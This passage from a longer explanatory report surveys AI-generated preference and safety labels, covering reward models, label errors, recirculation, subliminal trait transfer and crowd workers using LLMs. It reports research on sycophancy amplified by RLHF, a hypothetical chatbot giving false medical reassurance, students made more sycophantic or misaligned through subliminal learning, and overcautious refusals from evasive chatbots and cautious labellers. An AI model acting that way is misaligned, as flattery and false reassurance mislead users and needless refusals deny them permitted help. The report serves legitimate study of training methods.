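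The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from the model it started as. The process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the chatbot on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

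### Human labels for helpfulness, machine labels for harmlessness

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic trained a single reward model on 135,296 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer and 182,831 in which a language model chose the less harmful one. For each of its comparisons, the language model received a conversation, two possible answers and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model chose A or B, and the researchers used its probabilities for the two letters as the label.

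Machine labels made up 57% of the comparisons overall, but none of those for helpfulness and all of those for harmlessness. The training set therefore contained no human judgements of harm to compare with the machine's, although people did judge the finished chatbots. Bai and colleagues could have mixed the two kinds of label within each subject, but they wanted to show that the method worked without human labels for harm.

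"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gives several reasons for having a model label answers according to a short list of written principles. The model could stretch a small amount of careful human supervision, which would matter more as AI systems came to match or exceed human abilities. The list is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels, and a developer can change the objective by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new labels. Another aim was to remove a fault in the human labels. Crowd workers on an earlier project had rewarded evasive answers, and the resulting chatbot often refused to discuss anything controversial.

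In the new tests, crowd workers judged the chatbot trained on machine labels to be less harmful than the one trained on human labels. But these workers were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one when both were harmless, while the earlier workers had only been asked to pick the less harmful answer. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the change in instructions, and human labels collected under the new instructions might have led to that part of it too.

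Chatbots trained for too long on the machine labels became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues reduced these problems by rewording the principles, varying them from label to label and making the labels less extreme. When the labelling model reasoned before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% improved the chatbot. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a 4.6-point difference between the two answers' scores and a 60% label to a difference of only 0.4, so the limit keeps the reward model from learning extreme scores.

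### Who supplies safety labels now

Developers have since given models more of this work. In 2024, OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* described a language model that grades answers against detailed written rules. A small labelled dataset sets the weight of each rule, according to The Decoder. OpenAI found that chatbots trained this way were about as safe as those trained on human feedback and refused fewer safe requests. That December, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which generates training answers from written safety policies and needs no human-labelled answers.

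For GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, one reward model scored each answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scored its helpfulness. The final reward was

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A detailed answer to a dangerous question might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0.9 × 0 = 0. A refusal that suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The design depends on the safety score being right. If the safety model mistakenly gives the dangerous answer a 1, that answer's reward is 0.9, and training reinforces it more strongly than the refusal because its helpfulness score is higher.

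Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its chatbot Claude uses the company's constitution, a long statement of how Claude should behave, to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible answers. The announcement gives no figures for how many of these rankings people check.

### Correcting only the doubtful pairs

A developer who doesn't want to rely entirely on a model could have people correct its worst labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, claim that this can match full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. Their method works as follows:

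1. An LLM labels every pair, following a short description of the task.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and has it score the same pairs. The pairs are then put in order of the lead that the LLM's chosen answer has over the rejected one.
3. Where the lead is large, the developer keeps the LLM's label. Where the reward model strongly prefers the rejected answer, the developer reverses the label automatically. People label the doubtful pairs just above those.
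4. A new reward model trains on the trusted pairs and the human-labelled ones, with each human label repeated four times so that the machine labels don't swamp it. The developer then returns to step 2.

Xu and colleagues ran this loop on a random quarter of each dataset. People labeled 4% of that quarter in each round, so six rounds cover 24% of it, or 6% of the full dataset. The last reward model then labels the whole dataset.

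With GPT-4o as the labeller, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. On summaries of Reddit posts it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers also trained chatbots on the finished labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's. On HH-RLHF, the chatbot beat the starting model 58.1% of the time with the new method, 55.7% with human labels throughout and 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone. Without any human labels, repeating the loop brought almost no improvement.

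The method assumes that a wrong label is an exception to the pattern in similar pairs. If GPT-4o occasionally picks the wrong answer about a medicine, most similar pairs still have the right label, and the reward model scores that wrong answer only slightly above the right one, or below it. But if GPT-4o always picks a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one, the reward model learns the same preference and scores the wrong answer well above the right one. These pairs therefore join the trusted group and also train the next reward model.

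People check a sample from the trusted group, but it contains fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, which is at most about 40 for a quarter of HH-RLHF. If 1% of the trusted pairs share an error, a sample of 40 has a 67% chance of including none of them. Xu and colleagues intended this check to catch an LLM that has misunderstood the whole task, and the sample is too small to catch much else reliably.

Xu and colleagues also collected no new human labels for the experiment. They took the "human" corrections from the datasets' existing labels, which they had first cleaned. To do this, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the ones that conflicted with its scores, 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit data. Results on HH-RLHF gave some support for the cleaning, as a chatbot trained on the cleaned labels won 55.7% of its comparisons, compared with 51.0% for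 one trained on the originals. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF higher, at 39%.

The 6–7% figure is hard to apply elsewhere because the labels were cleaned. The original annotators agree with the cleaned labels on 75% of HH-RLHF's training pairs, which makes them about as accurate as the reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels. A developer who hired similar annotators would be correcting the LLM's labels with labels that are no better. A reward model also decided which human labels to keep, which favours a method that uses a reward model to find errors. The claim of parity is most plausible when the annotators are experts and the LLM's errors are scattered.

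### How optimisation magnifies a rare error

The errors that remain among the trusted pairs then meet reinforcement learning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(β × score),

where β is the strength of optimisation. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model means a higher β.

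Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers to medical questions falsely reassure the user that a dangerous symptom is harmless. An LLM labels random pairs of answers by choosing the better one. When a pair contains one falsely reassuring answer and one sound answer, the LLM chooses the falsely reassuring one 60% of the time. It labels all other pairs correctly. About 2% of pairs are mixed in this way, so the LLM mislabels about 1.2% of all pairs, and most developers would be very happy with the resulting accuracy of about 98.8%.

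The reward model learns to score false reassurance 0.41 higher than the alternative. If the answers are otherwise equally good, optimisation multiplies the odds of false reassurance by (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^β, or 1.5^β.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Answers with false reassurance |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 97% |

These strengths are realistic, because the DPO setting that Xu and colleagues used for HH-RLHF corresponds to a β of 10. Real training, however, does not reach the ideal result.

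If the LLM had labelled the mixed pairs at random, it would have been almost as accurate overall, with errors on 1% of all pairs instead of 1.2%. But the reward model would not have favoured false reassurance, and the share of false reassurance would have stayed at 1% however strong the optimisation, so training would not have produced the dangerous chatbot that resulted from the LLM's actual labels.

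Some conditions limit the effect. If the starting model never gives false reassurance, optimisation cannot make it more common. A few kinds of comparison with lopsided results can also outweigh many with close ones, because the average lead depends on the logarithm of the odds. Suppose false reassurance wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison but only 1% of the time in a tenth, equally common kind. It still wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average lead is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so gentle optimisation makes it rarer. The result of strong optimisation is harder to predict, because it favours the highest-scoring answers and the average matters less.

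Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average score and less common on the rest.

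Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to human labellers' preferences, and see this as an argument for using feedback from written rules or models instead. That would help only if the labelling model had not learned the same preference, and LLMs trained with RLHF may well have learned it.

The same process occurred in a commercial product, with harmless results. ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often, with a rise of 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), one reward signal was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, but in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers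 without that personality. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or models supplied the judgements behind the signal. False reassurance is harder to notice and count than mentions of goblins.

### Training on labels with known errors

Experiments on faulty preference labels mostly test random errors, which are less dangerous than errors concentrated in one kind of answer. The standard procedure, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows, is to reverse a fixed share of pairs at random. This reduces the accuracy of reward models fairly little. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half the training labels random lowered average accuracy on the test collection RewardBench from 84% to 76%. Accuracy on its safety questions was 90% with clean labels and stayed above 74% in every test except the one where all labels were random. A systematic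 shift in the labels also did little harm, but this appears to mean that labels were moved along a rating scale, which is different from mislabeling one kind of answer.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, come closer to the problem by making errors more likely on some answers than on others. They used yes-or-no labels on single answers instead of comparisons. One of their datasets was PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the labels reflect how severe the harm in an answer is. They kept 5% of the labels clean and used them to train a small network that estimates two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a true 1 became a 0, and ν, the chance that a true 0 became a 1. The corrected label is

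(observed label − ν) ÷ (1 − μ − ν).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with separate error rates for each item. If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.2, an observed label of 1 is corrected to 1.14 and an observed 0 to −0.29. An answer whose true label is 1 is labelled 1 nine times in ten, so its corrected label averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. If the true label is 0, the corrected label averages 0. Pan and colleagues apply the same principle to the reward model's training loss.

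Without correction, the reward model explained 65% of the variation in the clean test labels. A correction that assumed the same error rate for every answer raised this to 69%, and one that used separate rates raised it to 80%. Chatbots trained against the corrected reward model also scored higher on safety. One based on Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, compared with 0.67 when trained against the uncorrected model. On a second test, the correction raised its score from 0.29 to 0.52.

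So label errors that depend on content affect the chatbot's behaviour, and a few clean labels can remove part of the damage. But a formula produced these errors, whereas an LLM's real mistakes might be concentrated on one narrow subject, and a small set of clean labels would then include few examples of that subject. The comparison also doesn't include a chatbot trained only on clean labels, so it doesn't show how much damage remained.

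### When the labeller also marks the exam

Developers often use an LLM to evaluate the finished chatbot too. If the same LLM supplied the training data, it may rate the chatbot highly for reasons other than quality. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each LLM answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, then had all three LLMs compare the resulting models' answers to two standard sets of questions.

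The score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 62% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and in 38% when Gemini is, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 12 points higher, which is 24% of the average. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 24%, so the score, which is the mean of the two results, is 24%.

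The results were close to this. With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. With Qwen students, the scores were 27.9% and 21.9%. Li and colleagues then varied the connection between the judge and the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students.

| How the judge is connected to the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
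| Judge taught the model that wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| Judge is from the same series as the model that wrote them | 8.9% |
| Judge is from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |
| Judge supplied only preference labels, for DPO | 5.2% |

Training on an LLM's preference labels alone led to much less favouritism than training on its written answers, so the largest scores don't apply to a developer who uses an LLM only as a labeller. Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later test, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so asking a judge to watch for favouritism is unlikely to work. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples worked better, and cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

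GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage towards their own students, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. The score only measures disagreement between judges. These low scores may therefore be good news, but two judges that both overrated the same kind of answer would also score zero.

Li and colleagues studied general quality, not safety. A shared blind spot about harm would be worse than one about quality. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example now gives false reassurance in 37% of its medical answers. If the LLM that labelled the training pairs does not detect this fault, it can grade 10,000 of the medical answers and report no failures. A doctor who read 20 of them at random would find about seven.

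OpenAI used human reviewers to check its automatic graders' safety results for GPT-5. For 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without seeing the company's safety policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% for the older model o3, which supported the graders' results. The reviewers had done well on other knowledge work, but Yuan and colleagues don't describe them as specialists, so the reviewers could have missed dangers that only a specialist would recognise.

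### Filters for harmful requests

Developers also train classifiers that block harmful requests before a chatbot answers them. The labels apply to requests instead of answers, and the classifier can err by missing a harmful request or blocking a harmless one.

Bai and colleagues trained the chatbot in *Constitutional AI* on harmful prompts from both people and a model. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 prompts in attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers then showed examples to a language model, which wrote another 140,335, or 77% of the total. A developer could also train a filter on a collection like this. The machine-written prompts make it more than four times as large, but probably not four times as varied, because a model that continues from examples tends to produce more of the same. An attack that none of the crowd workers thought of may be missing from both parts. The collection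 also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, or a filter trained on it could learn to block anything that mentions a weapon or a drug.

There is some evidence that machine labels would cause needless refusals. Yuan and colleagues had a model sort requests into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning that the purpose is unclear. They found that it tended to be cautious and labelled some arguably dual-use requests malicious. They used these labels only to report results, but a filter trained on them would have learned the same caution. The LLMs that labelled the German TikTok comments also flagged too many about border control, and the models trained on their labels made the same error, sometimes with high confidence.

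Machine labels don't always increase refusals, however. Anthropic's evasive chatbot was trained on human labels, and OpenAI's rule-based grader reduced needless refusals. In both cases, the written instructions probably mattered more than whether humans or models followed them.

Judging a request by its apparent purpose is difficult for any labeller. Yuan and colleagues worded a request to o3 in two ways, both seeking the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It answered the version that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. They responded by judging the answer instead of the request. In a controlled comparison, this cut by a third the share of answers that human reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

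Missed harms are harder to trace to machine labels, partly because nobody complains about them. None of the experiments described here trains a filter on requests that a real LLM has mislabelled and counts the harmful ones that get through. There is reason to expect the number to grow after release, because users search for ways past a filter much as training exploits errors in a reward model. If attackers tell each other that the filter misses a certain disguise, more of them will use it. As with the coded insult earlier, the developer is likely to notice only if people keep labelling random samples of what the filter lets through.

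## When machine labels train the next labeller

Recirculation occurs when a model's labels enter a dataset that trains a later model, which then labels new data. For example, the requests that a filter lets through, and the labels it gave them, may later help to train its replacement. Some developers recirculate labels deliberately, to get more out of a few human labels. Others do it by accident, when they collect labelled data from the web and can't tell which labels came from a model.

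### A small error repeated

Suppose 5% of a platform's comments are hateful, and every labeller marks comments as hateful at 1.2 times the rate in its training data. The first labeller learns from accurate human labels and marks 6% of comments as hateful. If each later labeller learns only from the labels of the one before it, the second marks 7.2% and the seventeenth marks every comment.

Now suppose people label a random share h of each round's dataset. The share of comments labelled hateful becomes

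next share = h × 5% + (1 − h) × 1.2 × current share.

| Human labels in each round | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 25% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.25% |

The drift stays under control only if (1 − h) × 1.2 is below 1, so here people must label more than a sixth of each round. With fewer human labels, each round adds more error than the human labels remove. Real labellers don't exaggerate by the same factor every time, but whether or not they do, the drift can look harmless for a few rounds. After one round, the four datasets differ by half a percentage point.

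### Data feedback loops

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gave an early formal treatment of recirculation. The process starts with human labels only. In each round, people label m new items, the current model labels another k, and a new model trains on all the data labelled so far. The paper defines bias as the difference between the model's labels and human labels on a chosen statistic, such as the share of pictures labelled "female".

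Suppose no model ever adds more than δ to the bias of its training data, and people supply a share h of the new labels. The rest carry the model's bias, so in the long run

bias = (1 − h) × bias + δ, which gives bias = δ ÷ h.

Taori and Hashimoto prove this upper limit, which they write as δ × (m + k) ÷ m. If people supply a fifth of the new labels, the bias can grow to at most five times δ. In the table above, the amount the labeller adds grows with the share itself, so the dataset with 10% human labels has no such limit.

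The size of δ depends on how the model chooses between uncertain answers. In a set of pictures of female healthcare workers, two-thirds might be nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels them all "nurse", so the next model's training data shows no doctors among them. A model that samples, answering "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time and "doctor" otherwise, preserves the proportions. Sampling labels fewer of the pictures correctly (56% against 67%), so a builder who chose between the two models by accuracy would pick the one that distorts the dataset.

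Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks. In the first, a classifier sorted small pictures, half of them dogs. Over 90 rounds, the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures. The share labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The classifier gives the most likely answer, but classifiers that fit their training data almost exactly tend to behave like samplers on ambiguous pictures. The classifier's accuracy improved throughout because it had more data.

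The second task was to label who is doing what in a photograph. For activities that human labels associated with women, people had labelled about 70% of the subjects female. The first model labelled 90% female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the labels were machine labels and 95% when half were. Predictions for activities associated with men also became more male. In the 80% case, the first model accounted for 20 of the 27 percentage points, so most of the distortion was there before any label had been recirculated.

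In the third, GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences from the web. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. Training the model five times as long, so that it overfitted and behaved more like a sampler, brought the final figure down to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

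These models are small and old, but the doctor and nurse problem applies to any LLM that outputs only its top answer. Recording "67% nurse" instead of "nurse" would preserve the proportions without adding random errors, provided the LLM's probabilities are roughly right.

### Repeated self-labelling

Deliberately training a model on machine labels often helps at first. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) explains this for linear regression, where a model trains repeatedly on its own predictions. Each round filters out some of the random error left over from the original noisy labels, but also loses a little of the true pattern, which the model's own labels can't restore.

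A toy calculation shows the resulting U-shaped curve. Suppose the pattern starts with a variance of 1 and the noise with a variance of 0.2, and each round halves the noise's amplitude and keeps 95% of the true pattern. The squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 after one round and 0.02 after two, then climbs back to 0.05 by the fifth round and 0.16 by the tenth. A builder could therefore find self-labelling very useful or almost useless, depending on how many rounds they ran.

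Repeated self-labelling is standard in speech recognition, according to *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), and can keep a model from settling too early on the biases of the model it started from. The paper also cites work in which repeated self-labelling made results worse on recordings of mixed kinds.

Recent methods keep some trusted labels out of the relabelling loop. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses a small clean set to guide the correction of the other labels in every round, to stop errors from growing. *PerSPL* (2026) has a reward model relabel its own preference data, but restarts the model from random weights each time and fits the confidence scores only to comparisons that were labelled from the start. These precautions are sensible, but a clean set that never changes can't cover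 new kinds of item, such as a recently coined insult.

### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual decline of models trained on text or images that earlier models generated. Their output becomes more uniform with each generation, and unusual material disappears. When machine labels are reused for training, the inputs, such as comments and photographs, are still real and only their labels drift. Taori and Hashimoto assume this even in their language task, where a model generates the completions but every prompt comes from the same human source.

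With labels, as with model collapse, a steady supply of human data limits the damage, and rare answers disappear first, as the doctors did. The items themselves lose variety only if a model writes them as well as labelling them. Drifted labels are also easier to repair, because people can relabel the original comments.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In the cases so far, a person who read enough of the labels could find the error. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a kind of inheritance that reading may not reveal, and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as owls, and then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student, a fresh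 copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the one the teacher was told to love.

The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student named cats 3% of the time if training could adjust all its weights, and 87% of the time if training could adjust only a very small add-on to them. Feng and colleagues had expected such restrictions to suppress the effect. They also found that the effect grew with the number of lists, so a larger dataset does not protect against it.

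A preference for an animal is a harmless stand-in for more serious traits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that a student might acquire a teacher's harmful tendencies from a dataset in which every example is safe.

Cloud and colleagues explain the transfer by the models' shared starting point. The teacher is the original model with its weights shifted slightly. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to imitate the teacher, on any subject, tends to shift in the same direction. The researchers found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

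That condition now looks too strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer between small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it was usually much weaker than between models with the same starting point. In one family, 97% of students that shared the teacher's starting model gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students passed the same test, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The largest increases between different models often came after so much training that the student's general use of language suffered. Using a labeller from a different family therefore reduces the risk but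 does not remove it.

### Whether labels alone can carry a trait

A teacher that writes lists of numbers has far more room to leave traces than one that only answers "A" or "B". Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the same model, was told to love cats, lions or pandas. For each list, the researchers calculated how much those instructions raised the judge's probability of writing it. They marked the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

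Compared with a control, the student's preference for the judge's animal rose by 5.5 points for cats and 9.5 for lions, but by only 0.3 for pandas. Reversing the labels lowered the preference for all three, so the labels caused the shift. Magistrali and colleagues describe each comparison as carrying one bit of information. It carries somewhat more, because the judge's scores also determined which two of the five lists were paired, and there are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five.

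Ordinary LLM judges instead read two answers and choose one. When the researchers had their judge do this, the effect mostly vanished or went in the wrong direction. A judge trained to favour animals, not just instructed to, gave better results for lions and pandas but not for cats.

Repeating the process did not change the effect consistently either. In a second round, the trained student wrote new lists for the same judge. The effect grew for all three animals when the student imitated the preferred lists, and shrank for all three under DPO.

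A teacher can also pass on a trait by choosing which human-labelled pairs to keep. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, told a teacher to respond in Spanish and scored each pair in an existing dataset by how much that instruction increased the teacher's preference for the winning answer. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. Each pair is only slightly correlated with the trait, but the correlations add up over thousands of pairs. The effect also appeared in students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, and made every student it tested more sycophantic or more misaligned.

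So labels and selection can pass on a trait when someone uses the teacher's internal probabilities to bring it out. None of these experiments shows this happening by accident with an ordinary judge, or with labels such as "hateful" on real comments. Every label in an affected dataset may be defensible, so checking labels would not find the problem. A developer would have to test the student's behaviour on subjects that the dataset never mentions.

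### Human labels that come from a machine

Fresh human labels limit drift only if people produced them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded what 250 crowd workers typed, copied and pasted while answering a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged workers who copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. On Prolific, they flagged 8% of workers in the standard survey, 2% in a longer version and none when the instructions asked people not to use AI, compared with 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Earlier estimates of AI use were 33–46% for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk and about a third in an online survey that asked participants directly.

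These figures are for written answers, and nobody has measured how often crowd workers use LLMs to choose labels. The temptation is smaller when the answer is a single click. Of the workers whom Xu and Malkin flagged, 67% correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer easily, compared with 91% of the others. The flagged workers may have pasted the long answers and clicked through the rest without reading. Such clicking would add random errors to a dataset instead of copies of an LLM's mistakes.

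Some better-paid workers also hand their tasks to AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors hired to rate and improve ChatGPT's answers were fired for having AI do the work. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, says its contracts forbid using LLMs and that it removes anyone it catches.

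Copied labels do the most damage in the audit sample, because every correction described above measures the gap between human and machine labels. In the earlier example, the platform's model labels 9.25% of comments as hateful when the true share is 5%. If some annotators paste in that model's answers, the measured gap on their comments is zero.

| Audit labels copied from the model | Corrected estimate (true share 5%) |
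|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| 8% | 5.3% |
| 34% | 6.4% |
| 84% | 8.6% |

The model would also seem better than it is. With 34% of the audit labels copied, its measured error rate would be 3.5% instead of 5.25%, so the builder might buy fewer human labels next time. If the annotators used a different LLM, the damage would depend on how many mistakes the two models share.

Copied labels are hard to catch. Software that detects AI writing is unreliable even on long texts, and a label has no writing style to examine. Reviewers of OpenAI's contractors are told not to use such software, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Many researchers look for suspiciously fast work, but the workers whom Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected LLM use, but 29% of the workers then gave useless answers such as "yes" to open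 questions.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical check that needs only the labels. The builder has an LLM label the same items and looks separately at those to which it gave the same answer. Within such a group, each worker's score is

how often the worker matches a colleague on the same item − how often their answers match on two different items.

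Suppose the LLM marks a group of comments as hateful and is correct on 60% of them. Two careful workers agree on nearly every comment in the group, but their answers to two different comments match only 52% of the time, so each worker scores about 0.48, the difference between the two rates. A worker who copies the LLM answers "hateful" every time and matches a careful colleague 60% of the time, whether their answers are to the same comment or to different ones, and so scores zero. A worker who clicks at random also scores zero.

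The check works less well if workers copy from an LLM that makes different mistakes from the builder's own LLM, because the comparison then doesn't account for all the agreement between two copiers. It also can't reliably catch someone who reads each item and then decides whether to follow the LLM. Zhang and colleagues tested it on real human and LLM labels, but simulated the workers who cheated.

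### Recording where each label came from

Much of this would be easier to manage if datasets had a few extra columns recording the origin of every label. These would name the annotator, or the model with its version and prompt, and would give the date, whether the annotator had seen a machine's suggestion, and whether the item came from a random sample.

With those columns, a builder could calculate the share of human labels in each round instead of guessing at h, and keep a model's own labels out of the test set used to judge it. A developer who learned that one labeller mistakes religious advice for sexism could find every label it supplied and every model trained on those labels. Recording the labeller's base model would show where subliminal transfer is most likely.

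Researchers are inconsistent in how they handle LLM-written answers from crowd workers. In Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues' survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed LLM use. Of those 44, 57% had excluded the affected answers, 27% had kept some with a warning label, and 14% had kept some without any special treatment. Anyone who later trains a model on that last group's data will take it for human writing. Companies have had reason to worry about this for years. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google's researchers began to watermark the company's online translations so that its translation model would not learn from its own output.

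A record depends on honest reporting, so if a crowd worker secretly uses an LLM, the resulting labels will be recorded as human. The record still helps if the builder later discovers the deception, provided each label carries the worker's identifier. The builder can then remove everything that person supplied, send those items to someone else and recalculate the corrections.
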